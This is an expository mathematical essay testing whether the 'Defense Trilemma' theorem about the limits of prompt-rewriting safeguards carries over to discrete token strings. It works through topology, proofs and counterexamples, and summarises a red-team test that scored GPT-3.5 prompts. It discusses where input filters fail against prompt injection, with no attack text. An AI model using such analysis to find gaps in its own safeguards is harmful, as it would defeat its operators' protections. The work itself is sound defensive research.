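# Do topological impossibility results about AI safeguards hold for discrete inputs?

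## The question and the notions it needs

A language model is a program that continues text, and every current chatbot runs on one. Companies that deploy these models often add a filter, a second program that reads each prompt (the text a user sends) and may rewrite it before the model receives it. In 2026 researchers published the Defense Trilemma, a theorem about the limits of these filters. If the possible prompts form a connected space, then no continuous filter can both leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every response safe.

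Connectedness and continuity come from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness, with or without a measure of distance. Both notions suit a line or a surface, where one can move by arbitrarily small steps. A prompt, however, is a finite string of symbols from a fixed list, and no prompt lies halfway between "cat" and "car". The theorem may therefore reveal a weakness in real filters, or it may only describe a mathematical model that they do not fit. Other impossibility theorems about AI safeguards also rely on continuity and raise the same doubt.

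### Prompts, filters and scores

*Objective vs. Search* (Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel, 2026) describes how a tokeniser turns text into input for a language model. It cuts the characters into pieces, called tokens, from a finite list called the vocabulary, and the model receives the sequence of tokens. In the paper's toy vocabulary of a, aa and aaa, the text aaa could become ⟨a, aa⟩ or ⟨aa, a⟩, among others, and the tokeniser has to pick one. Let V be the vocabulary. A token string is a finite sequence of members of V, and V* is the set of all token strings. V* is infinite, but if a model accepts at most a fixed number of tokens, it has only finitely many possible inputs.

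A wrapper is a function D that takes a user's prompt and returns the prompt the model receives. It is written D: X → X, where X is the set of prompts. For example, a school might put a wrapper in front of its homework chatbot. The wrapper could leave "What is the capital of Peru?" unchanged but rewrite "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" as "How does a door lock work?"

Judging a wrapper requires a measure of harm. The score f(x) measures how unsafe the model's response to the prompt x is, and the threshold τ separates safe from unsafe. Models usually draw their tokens at random, so the response to a fixed prompt is a random variable, as *Prϵϵmpt* (2025), a work on sanitising sensitive prompts, explains. The score has to condense this into one number, such as an average. The safe region is S = {x : f(x) < τ}, so a prompt that scores exactly τ lies outside it.

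A wrapper is utility-preserving if D(x) = x for every x in S, which means it cannot change even a comma in a safe prompt. It is complete if f(D(x)) < τ for every x in X, which means the model receives only safe prompts. Each condition is easy to meet alone. A wrapper that returns every prompt unchanged is utility-preserving, and one that replaces every prompt with "Hello" is complete, provided "Hello" is safe.

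Both conditions are just as easy to meet on a short list of prompts. *From Discrete to Continuous*, a page on the Defense Trilemma's website, has an example with four prompts that score 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, and a threshold of 0.50. If D keeps the first two prompts and turns the other two into the first, it is utility-preserving and complete. Any obstacle to a perfect wrapper therefore has to come from the topology.

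### The notions from topology

A topology on a set X is a choice of which subsets of X count as open. The empty set and X itself must be open, and so must every union of open sets and every intersection of two of them. In the usual topology on the interval [0,1], a subset U is open if, for each point of U, all points of [0,1] within some positive distance of it also belong to U. So [0, 0.5) is open, but [0, 0.5] is not, because points just to the right of 0.5 fall outside it.

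A function D: X → Y is continuous if, for every open V ⊆ Y, the set D⁻¹(V) of points that D sends into V is open in X. On the interval, this is the familiar idea of a graph without jumps. For example, let D(x) = x for x < 0.5 and D(x) = 0 for x ≥ 0.5. D sends the points of [0, 0.1) ∪ [0.5, 1] into the open set [0, 0.1). This union contains 0.5 but none of the points just to its left, so it is not open and D is not continuous. If x is also the score and 0.5 the threshold, D is a filter that engineers might well build, which leaves safe prompts unchanged and replaces all others with one harmless prompt.

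In the discrete topology every subset is open, so D⁻¹(V) is open for any function D, and every function on X is therefore continuous. For example, the open sets of {0,1} are ∅, {0}, {1} and {0,1}.

A space is connected if it can't be split into two disjoint nonempty open sets. The interval [0,1] is connected, but a discrete space with more than one point is not. For example, {0} and {1} split the discrete space {0,1}. A space is Hausdorff if any two distinct points have disjoint open sets around them, as 0.2 and 0.6 do in [0,1] with [0, 0.4) and (0.4, 1]. The two-point set becomes connected if only ∅ and {0,1} are open, but then it is not Hausdorff. *Formal Framework*, another page on the website, lists both properties among the premises of the wrapper theorem.

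A metric measures nearness by a distance d(x,y) that is zero exactly when x = y, is the same in both directions, and satisfies d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z). On [0,1] the usual distance is |x − y|, and on the two-point set the distance between the points can be 1. For token strings, the distance can be the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other. Every metric defines a topology in the way described above for the interval.

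The Lipschitz constant of D is the largest factor by which D can stretch a distance. Formally, it is the smallest K with d(D(x), D(y)) ≤ K·d(x,y) for all x and y. For D(x) = x² on [0,1] it is 2, because |x² − y²| = (x + y)·|x − y| and x + y can be arbitrarily close to 2. The function with the jump at 0.5 has no Lipschitz constant, because two points on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close while their values differ by almost 0.5. Every function on a finite set has a Lipschitz constant, and we can still use its size to distinguish functions that change gradually from those that jump sharply, which we cannot do with continuity in the discrete topology.

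A fixed point of a function D is a point x with D(x) = x. The function D(x) = 1 − x on [0,1] has the fixed point 0.5. On the two-point set {0, 1}, the same formula swaps 0 and 1, so it has no fixed point.

A retraction is a continuous map r: X → A, where A is a subset of X and r(a) = a for every a in A. For example, r(x) = min(x, 0.5) is a retraction of [0,1] into [0, 0.5], and sending both points of the discrete set {0, 1} to 0 is a retraction into {0}. If 0 stands for a safe prompt and 1 for an unsafe one, the second map is also a perfect wrapper. In general, a continuous wrapper is both utility-preserving and complete exactly when it is a retraction of the prompts into the safe region. The Defense Trilemma amounts to the claim that no such retraction exists.

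### Four things that "it holds for discrete inputs" can mean

A much older theorem makes a good test case. Every continuous function D from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point, because D(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, and so equals 0 somewhere on the interval. Does the theorem still hold if we replace the interval with the ten points 0, 1/9, 2/9, …, 1?

In the *literal* sense, the question is whether the premises are true of the ten points themselves. With the discrete topology, every function is continuous, but the premises fail because the space is not connected, which the proof requires. The conclusion also fails, because D(x) = 1 − x sends i/9 to (9 − i)/9, which is never the same point since 9 is odd. For wrappers, the literal question is whether some topology on the token strings satisfies all the premises at once.

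In the *embedding* sense, one places the discrete points inside a continuous space and applies the theorem there. Joining the plotted values of D at the ten points gives a continuous function on [0,1] with a fixed point at 0.5, which is not one of the ten points. Language models already have such a space, because they turn each token into a list of numbers. Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, treat the tokens as a finite sample from a region of that space, which is usually Euclidean. *From Discrete to Continuous* uses the embedding approach when it extends the scores of its four prompts to a continuous function on a connected space and applies the wrapper theorem to that function. The failure then lies somewhere in the space, but this argument doesn't show that it occurs at a prompt somebody could type.

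The *analogue* sense requires a new theorem about finite sets, with a premise that replaces continuity. Suppose the points are numbered 0 to n and D sends neighbours to points at most one step apart, that is, |D(i+1) − D(i)| ≤ 1. Then D has a fixed point or swaps two neighbours. To prove this, let g(i) = D(i) − i, so that g(0) ≥ 0 and g(n) ≤ 0. If g is never 0, there is some i with g(i) ≥ 1 and g(i+1) ≤ −1. But g drops by at most 2 from one point to the next, so g(i) = 1 and g(i+1) = −1, which means D(i) = i+1 and D(i+1) = i. For example, on the ten points, D(x) = 1 − x swaps 4/9 and 5/9.

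In the *numerical* sense, a bound remains. Let D send neighbours up to K steps apart, for some K ≥ 1. By the same argument, g drops by at most K + 1 where it changes sign, so some point moves by at most (K + 1)/2 steps. On a grid of a thousand steps with K = 3, some point moves by no more than 0.002 of the interval, which for most purposes is as good as a fixed point. If D can send neighbours to opposite ends, K can be as large as n, and the bound grows to about half the interval, which makes it nearly worthless. No better bound holds in general, because for odd n the function that sends the lower half of the points to the top and the upper half to the bottom attains this one.

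### Why the answers can differ

Economists had this argument earlier in social choice theory, which studies rules for turning a list of individual preferences into one social preference. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) notes that the inputs to these rules may vary discretely, as ballots do, or continuously, as utility functions can. Around 1980 Graciela Chichilnisky proved that on some spaces of preferences no continuous rule treats all individuals alike and also respects unanimity. Baigent and Huang (1990), in *Topological Social Choice*, objected that any function is continuous under some topology, such as the discrete one, and that a finite framework would suit the underlying problem better. Lauwers (1999), in a survey also titled *Topological Social Choice*, called the demand for continuity "controversial". He found the discrete topology natural for a list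 of candidates, and continuity natural where the options fill a connected region and people cannot tell close ones apart. Baigent (2010) returned to the justification of continuity in *Topological theories of social choice*, and Fang (2026), in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, proved a theorem for finitely many alternatives using an order condition instead of continuity.

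Baigent and Huang also distinguished a claim from its formal expression, noting that one claim may have several expressions, and this explains much of the confusion. Their claim was that small changes in individual preferences should not cause large changes in the social preference. *Formal Framework* starts from a similar claim about wrappers, that two almost identical prompts should receive almost the same treatment. Continuity expresses this claim well on an interval. On a discrete space every function is continuous, so requiring continuity rules nothing out, but requiring a small Lipschitz constant still does. The answer for discrete inputs can therefore be no if the result is read literally, as a statement about continuity, and yes if it is read numerically, as one about Lipschitz constants, even though both conditions express the same informal claim.

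A finite substitute for continuity can also be a stronger condition than continuity itself. Huang (2004), in *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?*, examined the condition that a smaller change in individual preferences never changes the social preference more than a larger one does. Bending a rubber sheet is continuous but easily violates this condition, and Huang found that the condition is almost rigid on many continuous spaces. An impossibility theorem that assumes it may be true of finite sets and still exclude far fewer rules than the continuous theorem it is modelled on. The analogue sense therefore depends on a judgement about whether the finite theorem's premise is comparable to continuity.

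For token strings, continuity can be an empty condition or a substantial one, depending on how it is stated. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, measured the distance between two strings of equal length by the fraction of positions where they differ. Their result covers decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture of language models, provided the numbers that encode each token and its position stay within a bounded region. They proved that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that two strings of equal length with the same last token that differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions give next-token probabilities within ε of each other. This is a substantial claim because the same δ must work for strings of every length. If δ could depend on the length n, any δ below 1/n would work trivially, because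 two different strings of length n differ in at least a fraction 1/n of their positions.

Pasten and colleagues also tried this on working models, with a prompt of 190 zeros and 100 random variants of it at each level of change. None of the variants with one changed symbol altered the next token of any model they tested.

That result is about models, though, and it excludes the last token. The wrapper is a separate program, and its designer can make its output change as sharply as they like between similar prompts. The school's wrapper might use a keyword rule that rewrites any question about a lock but passes any question about a clock, even if the two questions differ by only one token. *Limitations & Counter-examples*, also on the Defense Trilemma's website, lists keyword filters and hard blocklists among the filters that the theorem does not cover.

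## A topological impossibility theorem for prompt wrappers

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, asked whether a wrapper can protect a language model from every prompt injection, an attack in which a text contains instructions that the operator does not want the model to follow. They proved that a wrapper D cannot be both utility-preserving and complete under certain conditions. The proof assumes that the prompts form a connected Hausdorff space X, that D and the score f are continuous functions on X, and that at least one prompt scores below the threshold τ and at least one scores above it.

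The result is called a trilemma because it counts continuity as a third property of the wrapper. A designer can have any two of continuity, utility preservation and completeness, but not all three. This follows from a sharper theorem about where the wrapper fails. Under the same conditions, if D is utility-preserving, there is a prompt z with f(z) = τ and D(z) = z. The wrapper passes z to the model unchanged, so the score stays at τ. Completeness requires a score strictly below τ, so this one prompt makes D incomplete.

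### Proof of the boundary theorem

A set is closed if its complement is open. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is the smallest closed set that contains A. On [0,1], for example, the closure of [0, 0.5) is [0, 0.5]. Let S be the safe region and Fix(D) the set of fixed points of D. *T1 · Boundary Fixation*, a page on the Defense Trilemma's website, divides the proof into five steps.

1. Fix(D) is closed. To see this, take a prompt x that D moves. Since X is Hausdorff, there are disjoint open sets A around x and B around D(x). Since D is continuous, the set of points in A that D sends into B is open. It contains x, and D moves every point in it, because no point lies in both A and B. So the points that D moves form an open set. This step uses the Hausdorff property and the continuity of D.
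2. Fix(D) contains S, because D is utility-preserving.
3. Fix(D) therefore contains cl(S), because it is a closed set that contains S.
4. S is not closed. It is open, because f is continuous and S consists of the points that f sends below τ. If S were also closed, S and its complement would split X into two disjoint open sets. Both would be nonempty, because some prompts score below τ and others above it. This contradicts the connectedness of X.
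5. So some point z lies in cl(S) but not in S. Since z is outside S, f(z) ≥ τ. The set where f ≤ τ is closed and contains S, so it also contains z, and f(z) ≤ τ. Hence f(z) = τ, and D(z) = z by step 3.

For example, on the interval [0,1] with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, the wrapper must satisfy D(x) = x for every x below 0.5. Because D is continuous, D(0.5) = 0.5 as well.

Bhatt and colleagues point out that the theorem does not imply that D fixes every prompt with a score of τ. Suppose f rises to τ = 0.5 at x = 0.4, stays level until x = 0.6 and then rises again. All points from 0.4 to 0.6 score τ, but only 0.4 lies in the closure of the safe region, so D can map the others to safe prompts.

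*The Five-Step Boundary Proof*, another page on the website, says that without the Hausdorff property "the entire argument collapses". The conclusion D(z) = z does depend on the property, but the trilemma holds without it. Let h(x) = f(D(x)) − f(x), the change in score that the wrapper causes. The function h is continuous and real-valued, so the set where h = 0 is closed, whether or not X is Hausdorff. This set contains S, so it contains cl(S) and the point z from step 5. Hence f(D(z)) = f(z) = τ, and D is not complete.

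The proof does need connectedness, because step 4 fails without it. *Meta-Theorem* reduces the whole proof to the set-theoretic statement that if D fixes every safe prompt and Fix(D) is not equal to S, then D also fixes a prompt outside S. The page presents this as a common core for continuous and finite spaces. But a complete, utility-preserving wrapper always has Fix(D) = S, because any prompt it leaves unchanged must score below τ. Assuming that Fix(D) differs from S therefore amounts to assuming that the wrapper is not perfect. Steps 1 to 4 prove this assumption on a connected space, but it can be false on a finite set. For example, it is false for the wrapper on four prompts that keeps the two safe ones and turns the other two into the first. mbhatt1's *Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, the description of the proofs on the code-sharing site GitHub, nevertheless extends the result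 to "discrete token spaces" for any wrapper with some mechanism that keeps Fix(D) from equalling S. Whether the result holds for token strings therefore depends on whether such a mechanism exists.

### How bad is a score of exactly τ?

On the same interval, with f(x) = x, the wrapper D(x) = min(x, τ) is continuous, with Lipschitz constant 1. It leaves every safe prompt unchanged and turns every other prompt into τ, so no output scores above the threshold. If τ = 0.5, for example, the worst prompt, with a score of 1, becomes a prompt with a score of 0.5.

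D still fails under the theorem, but only because completeness requires f(D(x)) < τ. If the definition required f(D(x)) ≤ τ, D would meet all three requirements, and the trilemma would be false on the interval. On other spaces, whether a continuous wrapper can meet this weaker requirement depends on the shape of the safe region. If safe prompts surround an unsafe area, there may be no such wrapper.

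If the response to z is dangerous because danger begins at a score of τ, then the designer has set the threshold too high. Since z lies in the closure of the safe region and f is continuous, there are safe prompts with scores as close to τ as one likes. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, some prompts score 0.499 and others 0.4999, and the responses to some of these prompts are almost as dangerous as the response to z by the same score. But the definition calls all these prompts safe and forbids the wrapper to change them, so no wrapper that obeys it could correct the designer's mistake.

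Bhatt and colleagues concede in their limitations that if behaviour at the threshold is benign, "the theorem is true but harmless". They advise designers to choose τ so that a response scoring τ is a polite refusal. In *The Engineering Prescription*, their page of practical advice, they call the impossibility "operationally uninteresting" in that case.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 shrinks the safe region, so a wrapper such as min(x, 0.3) may now alter every prompt with a score between 0.3 and 0.5. The loss is small if few people send such prompts, but it could be considerable if many legitimate questions about medicines or computer security fall in that range.

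### Weaker forms of utility preservation

So far, a wrapper has to return each safe prompt unchanged, which rules out even a wrapper that corrects spelling. Bhatt and colleagues therefore consider wrappers that may rewrite safe prompts as long as the score stays the same, that is, f(D(x)) = f(x) for every x in S. The same argument with h gives a prompt z with f(z) = τ and f(D(z)) = τ, although D may now replace z with a different prompt. The trilemma therefore holds for these wrappers too.

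Bhatt and colleagues then allow the score of a safe prompt to change by up to ε, so that |f(D(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in S. Now h ≥ −ε on S, and the set where h ≥ −ε is closed, so it contains z, and f(D(z)) ≥ τ − ε. They present this as a form in which the impossibility survives, but it does not show that completeness is impossible, because a score of at least τ − ε can still be below τ.

On the interval, let τ = 0.5, ε = 0.01, and D(x) = min(x, 0.49). This wrapper is continuous, and it is complete because no output scores above 0.49. The only safe prompts it changes are those that score between 0.49 and 0.5, and it lowers their scores by less than 0.01. The same construction works for every positive ε below τ. With this tolerance, the theorem limits only the safety margin. A wrapper that changes the scores of safe prompts by at most ε cannot push all outputs more than ε below the threshold.

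A still weaker condition would only require that safe prompts stay safe. Bhatt and colleagues note that a wrapper that turns every prompt into the same safe prompt would meet this condition, although it makes the model useless. They use the conditions on scores to exclude such a wrapper. But two prompts with the same score can be requests for different things, such as a cake recipe and a train timetable, so a wrapper that preserves scores can still change what the user asked for.

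### A bound near the fixed point

The boundary theorem guarantees at least one prompt that the wrapper fails to make safe, and sometimes there is exactly one. On [0,1] with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, let D(x) = min(x, 1 − x). This wrapper folds the upper half onto the lower half, so 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 1 becomes 0. It is continuous and utility-preserving, and it maps every prompt except 0.5 to an output that scores below 0.5.

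To get more than one point, Bhatt and colleagues add Lipschitz constants. Suppose X has a metric d, f has Lipschitz constant L and D has Lipschitz constant K. Then for every prompt x,

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L·K·d(x,z).

The proof takes two lines. Since D(z) = z, the distance from D(x) to z is at most K·d(x,z). Since f(z) = τ, the score of D(x) differs from τ by at most L times that distance.

The bound limits how far below the threshold the wrapper can push a prompt near z, but doesn't show that any prompt stays above it. The folding wrapper, for which L = K = 1, meets the bound exactly, because the prompt 0.6 is 0.1 away from z = 0.5 and its rewrite scores 0.4. *T2 · ε-Robust Constraint* also notes that the bound is tight.

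That page lists a positive "measure of failure" for this result, where measure is the general term for length, area or volume. The set being measured consists of all prompts that score from τ − ε to τ. If some prompt scores below τ − ε, the set's volume in n dimensions is at least Vₙ·(ε/4L)ⁿ, where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. But all these prompts are safe by definition, except those that score exactly τ. As Bhatt and colleagues remark, the wrapper leaves the safe prompts unchanged because utility preservation requires it. The set's volume therefore doesn't measure how often a wrapper fails.

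### When prompts stay strictly unsafe

Only one of the continuous theorems yields outputs with scores strictly above τ. It uses a further constant, ℓ, which measures how fast the score changes in the directions in which D moves prompts:

ℓ = sup |f(D(x)) − f(x)| / d(D(x), x),

where x ranges over all prompts that D moves, and sup stands for the smallest number that none of these ratios exceeds. If D moves nothing, ℓ = 0. Since L covers all directions, ℓ ≤ L.

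*T3 · Persistent Unsafe Region* explains the proof as a budget. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to D(x) is at most d(x,z) + d(z,D(x)), which is at most (K+1)·d(x,z). Each unit of that distance lowers the score by at most ℓ, so

f(D(x)) ≥ f(x) − ℓ(K+1)·d(x,z).

So if x scores more than τ + ℓ(K+1)·d(x,z), its rewrite still scores above τ. The prompts that satisfy this condition form an open set. If this set is nonempty, it has positive measure under any measure that is positive on every nonempty open set.

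The set is nonempty if the score rises steeply enough at z. Let G be the length of the gradient of f at z. If G > ℓ(K+1), then a short step from z in the direction of the gradient leads to a prompt whose score the wrapper cannot lower to τ.

The theorem is vacuous when ℓ = L. Since f has Lipschitz constant L, no prompt x can score more than τ + L·d(x,z), which is at most τ + L(K+1)·d(x,z), so the set of prompts that must stay unsafe is empty. The condition G > ℓ(K+1) can hold only if ℓ is less than half of L, because G is at most L and K is at least 1. K is at least 1 because a wrapper that leaves two different safe prompts unchanged does not shrink the distance between them.

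Suppose a prompt has two features, a for how dangerous its topic is and b for how forceful its wording is, and its score is 12a + 5b. The score's steepest rate of increase is √(12² + 5²) = 13, so L = G = 13. If a wrapper can soften the wording but not change the topic, it moves prompts only along b, so ℓ = 5 and the condition becomes 13 > 5(K+1), or K < 1.6. Such a wrapper must leave some unsafe prompts unsafe if it stretches distances by less than a factor of 1.6.

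If the wrapper instead changes both features and moves each unsafe prompt straight to the nearest point with score τ, then K = 1 and ℓ = 13, and the theorem's condition would require 13 > 26. The condition has to fail here, because none of this wrapper's outputs scores above τ. The theorem therefore applies only to continuous wrappers that change prompts in ways that hardly affect the score, and the designer chooses which changes to make. In their tests, Bhatt and colleagues found ℓ = L for every stepwise wrapper that moved any prompts.

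They also draw a dilemma from the condition. If K is below G/ℓ − 1, some prompts stay strictly unsafe; otherwise, the theorem cannot rule out success. *Defense Dilemma*, the corresponding page on the website, describes a large K as a second kind of failure, with a wide band of prompts that the wrapper cannot push far below τ. The bound near the fixed point implies the opposite, because it guarantees that a rewritten prompt stays within ε of the threshold only if the original lies within ε/(L·K) of z, a distance that shrinks as K grows. A designer who accepts a larger K gives up some smoothness, but the theorems do not show that the wrapper then fails.

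### Randomness, conversations and tools

A wrapper could also choose its rewrite at random. Let g(x) be the average score of the rewrites of x. Bhatt and colleagues show that if g is continuous and g(x) = f(x) for every safe x, then some prompt z has f(z) = g(z) = τ. The same argument with h proves this, with g in place of f∘D. At z, either the rewrite scores exactly τ with probability one, or the wrapper has a positive probability of producing a rewrite that scores above τ.

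A random wrapper can let seriously harmful prompts through even if its average score is only τ. Suppose that on [0,1], with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged. It passes any other prompt x with probability 0.5/x and replaces it with 0 otherwise. The average score never exceeds 0.5, but the worst prompt, x = 1, reaches the model half the time. The theorem does not require such a wrapper, since the deterministic wrapper min(x, τ) has the same average scores. *Stochastic Impossibility* also notes that the theorem does not apply to a wrapper whose probability of rejecting a prompt jumps at the threshold, because the jump makes g discontinuous.

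Bhatt and colleagues apply the boundary theorem separately to each turn of a multi-turn conversation. The score and the wrapper may depend on all earlier turns, provided both are continuous in the new prompt and some prompts at each turn score below τ and others above it. Each turn then has its own prompt with a score of exactly τ that the wrapper leaves unchanged, but these failures do not compound across turns.

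*Multi-Turn Impossibility* argues that long conversations favour the attacker because the attacker's highest score so far can never fall. But no running maximum can fall, even one taken over the outputs of a perfect wrapper.

The last extension covers chains in which the model's tools process the prompt after the wrapper. The boundary theorem applies to the whole chain if it is continuous and returns every safe prompt unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues admit that arbitrary tools do not behave this way, and a search engine clearly doesn't, since it turns a question into a list of results. The Lipschitz constants of the stages multiply, so ten stages with a constant of 2 can stretch distances by a factor of 1,024. This loosens the bound on the chain near the fixed point.

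### What happens when a premise fails

Bhatt and colleagues give a counterexample for each of three premises. For connectedness, they use the discrete space {0, 1}, where 0 is safe and 1 is unsafe. Sending both points to 0 is continuous and makes a perfect wrapper. *The Five-Step Boundary Proof* and *Limitations & Counter-examples* both mistakenly describe the map in the disconnected case as discontinuous. If it were discontinuous, the example would not show that the theorem needs connectedness.

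The example for continuity is the filter on the interval that jumps at 0.5 and replaces every unsafe prompt with 0. The example for utility preservation is a constant wrapper, which turns every prompt into the same safe one.

A school or company would have little use for the constant wrapper, but the filter with a jump resembles many real safeguards. *The Defense Trilemma*, the website's page on the main theorem, compares it to a blocklist. Bhatt and colleagues exclude such filters from their result, along with discrete classifiers, which sort prompts into a few categories, and systems that may reject or redirect a prompt instead of rewriting it. The result also does not cover methods that do not act on the prompt, such as safety training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters and human review. Nor does it cover combinations of several defenses or systems that adjust the threshold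 from one prompt to the next.

These exclusions remove much of what the paper was meant to explain. In their introduction, Bhatt and colleagues list classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defenses with the structure D: X → X. Such a classifier usually leads to a yes-or-no decision, which is a jump.

*Formal Framework* defends continuity by arguing that learned classifiers are "effectively continuous" because they output a continuous number. That number may well vary continuously with the input, and the defense holds for systems that pass it on or rewrite a prompt gradually. It fails when a system acts on whether the number exceeds a cut-off, for example by blocking every prompt above it, because two prompts with almost the same number can then receive opposite treatment.

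The counterexamples also show that giving up continuity makes a wrapper less predictable, though not less safe as the theorem defines safety. The filter with a jump treats the prompts 0.499 and 0.5 completely differently, so a small change in wording, or a small error in measuring the score, can decide whether a user gets an answer. People who ask legitimate questions near the threshold would notice this.

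### What the computer check covers

Bhatt and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Their 46 files contain about 360 theorems. According to *Lean Dependency Graph*, the files contain no "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing proof, and use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. So there is no reason to doubt that the conclusions follow from the premises as the files state them.

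The Lean version of the boundary theorem assumes that X is connected and that f and D are continuous, so anyone applying the theorem to a real system has to establish these premises separately. The collection includes a version for Euclidean space, which is connected, but Lean cannot determine whether a language model's prompts form such a space.

A theorem can also pass the check without having any content. One of the earlier files proves the theorem about strictly unsafe prompts with L in place of ℓ. The set of prompts that must stay unsafe is then always empty, as it is whenever ℓ = L. Lean still accepts the proof, because any claim about every member of an empty set is true. Bhatt and colleagues noticed the weakness and added a file that uses ℓ.

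The check of the random case is also narrower than its name suggests. The Lean statement involves no probabilities, only two continuous functions f and g that agree on the safe region. A reader has to supply the step from a random wrapper to its average score g, and has to know that g is continuous.

Bhatt and colleagues address the gap between the boundary theorem and token strings in two ways. They extend scores observed at finitely many prompts to a continuous function on a connected space, and they prove a separate theorem for finite sets about wrappers that never send two prompts to the same output. Neither result makes the set of token strings a connected space, and the boundary theorem can apply directly to that set only under a topology that makes it connected.

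## Why no topology on token strings satisfies the theorem

Two different token strings are always at least one edit apart, so the only string within distance 1/2 of "cat" is "cat" itself. Each string on its own is therefore an open set, and so is any collection of strings. This means the edit distance gives V* the discrete topology.

A perfect wrapper exists in this topology if at least one prompt is safe. Pick a safe prompt s, and let D(x) = x for every safe x and D(x) = s for every other x. D is utility-preserving and complete by construction, and it is continuous because every function on a discrete space is. The two-point counterexample of Bhatt and colleagues is the smallest case of this construction. The proof of the boundary theorem fails here because it requires a safe region that is not closed. In the discrete topology the safe region is closed, so its closure contains no point outside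 the region that could serve as z.

In their own tests, Bhatt and colleagues sorted prompts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo into a grid, by how indirectly each prompt asked for unsafe content and how strongly it invoked authority. They filled 82 cells, 66 of which scored above the threshold of 0.5. They then calculated what would happen if a wrapper could move each prompt a limited number of steps across the grid. 55 cells stayed above the threshold with one step, 3 with five steps, and none with eight. The theorem does not apply to such a wrapper because the 82 cells, with distances between them, form a discrete space, which is not connected. Bhatt and colleagues instead say that the wrapper is "not topologically continuous", but every wrapper on a discrete space is continuous.

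The grid also lacks the prompt z that the theorem predicts. Among the ten cells on the border between safe and unsafe, the score closest to the threshold of 0.5 was 0.375 away from it. Bhatt and colleagues expect this gap to vanish on a finer grid. That would require prompts with scores ever closer to 0.5, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such prompts exist.

### A proof that covers every topology

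Perhaps some other topology makes V* connected and lets the theorem apply. There are many candidates, but a short argument rules them all out.

The set V* is countable because we can list its members by length, starting with the empty string, then the finitely many strings of one token, then those of two tokens, and so on. Every continuous real-valued score f on a countable connected space X is constant.

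To prove this, suppose f takes two different values a < b. Only countably many numbers occur as scores, but there are uncountably many numbers between a and b, so some number c between them is not the score of any prompt. The sets {x : f(x) < c} and {x : f(x) > c} are open because f is continuous. They are disjoint, and together they contain all of X because no prompt has score c. Neither is empty, since one contains a prompt with score a and the other a prompt with score b. This contradicts the connectedness of X.

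The boundary theorem assumes that one prompt scores below τ and another above it, which is impossible if the score is constant. Its premises therefore cannot all be true of token strings, whatever the topology. Weakening the conditions on the wrapper or the Hausdorff condition would not help, because the proof that the score is constant uses neither. The same proof covers the theorems with Lipschitz constants and the versions for random wrappers, conversations and chains of tools, because they too assume a connected space and a continuous score that takes values on both sides of the threshold. Adding images or sound recordings to the prompts would not help either, since a computer stores them as finite strings of bits, of which there are only countably many.

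Besides the premises failing, a perfect continuous wrapper exists under any topology on V* that makes f continuous, provided that some prompt s is safe and no prompt scores exactly τ. Under these conditions, the safe region and its complement, {x : f(x) > τ}, are both open. The wrapper that replaces every unsafe prompt with s is perfect, and it is continuous on V* because it is continuous on each of these two open sets. If a prompt does score exactly τ, we can raise the threshold by an arbitrarily small amount to a number that is not a score, because the scores are countable.

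A failure like the one in the theorem can therefore occur on a countable set only if some prompt's score equals the threshold. For example, let the prompts be the rational numbers from 0 to 1, with the usual distance and f(x) = x. If τ = 0.5, a continuous wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though this space is disconnected. If τ = √2/3, which is irrational, no prompt has a score of τ, and a perfect continuous wrapper exists.

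### Connected spaces that are not Hausdorff

Digital topology, which grew out of computer image analysis, studies connectedness in finite sets of pixels and provides examples of connected finite spaces. On the points 1 to 5, for instance, we can define a set as open if it contains 1 and 3 whenever it contains 2, and contains 3 and 5 whenever it contains 4. This space is connected because, if it were split into two disjoint open sets, the set containing 2 and the set containing 4 would both contain 3, so they would be the same set and would contain every point. The space is not Hausdorff, because every open set containing 2 also contains 1.

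Any continuous score on these five points is constant, as the general proof requires. If f(1) differed from f(2), the points with scores closer to f(2) than to f(1) would form an open set that contains 2 but not 1, and no such set exists. The same argument applies to every other pair of neighbours.

If we drop the score and require only that the safe prompts form an open set, a perfect continuous wrapper can exist on a connected space. Suppose 1, 2 and 3 are safe, and let D(x) = min(x, 3). This wrapper leaves the safe points unchanged and sends 4 and 5 to 3. It is continuous because D sends 3, 4 and 5 into any open set that contains 3, so the condition on 4 holds, and the condition on 2 carries over directly. Step 1 of the boundary proof fails here because the fixed points 1, 2 and 3 do not form a closed set.

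Whether a perfect wrapper can be continuous depends on which points are safe. If only 1, 3 and 5 are safe, the wrapper must send 2 to one of them. If it were continuous, the set of points it sends there would be open, and any open set containing 2 also contains 1 and 3. So 1 and 3 would go to the same point, which is impossible because a perfect wrapper leaves safe points unchanged.

There are also infinite examples. DeVito and Parker (2018), in *A series of series topologies on ℕ*, give each positive integer a positive weight and call a set closed if its total weight is finite or it is the whole space. They prove that the space is connected exactly when the weights sum to infinity, and that it is then not Hausdorff. Different weights produce as many essentially different topologies as there are real numbers. Numbering the token strings transfers each of these topologies to V*.

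Every continuous score is constant on these connected spaces too. If the safe region again only has to be open, the unsafe prompts must have finite total weight. The map D, which replaces every unsafe prompt with s, is then continuous. For any closed set other than V*, the prompts that D sends into it are some of the set's own members and perhaps the unsafe prompts, which together still have finite total weight. Connectedness alone therefore again does not rule out a perfect wrapper.

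### Countable spaces that are connected and Hausdorff

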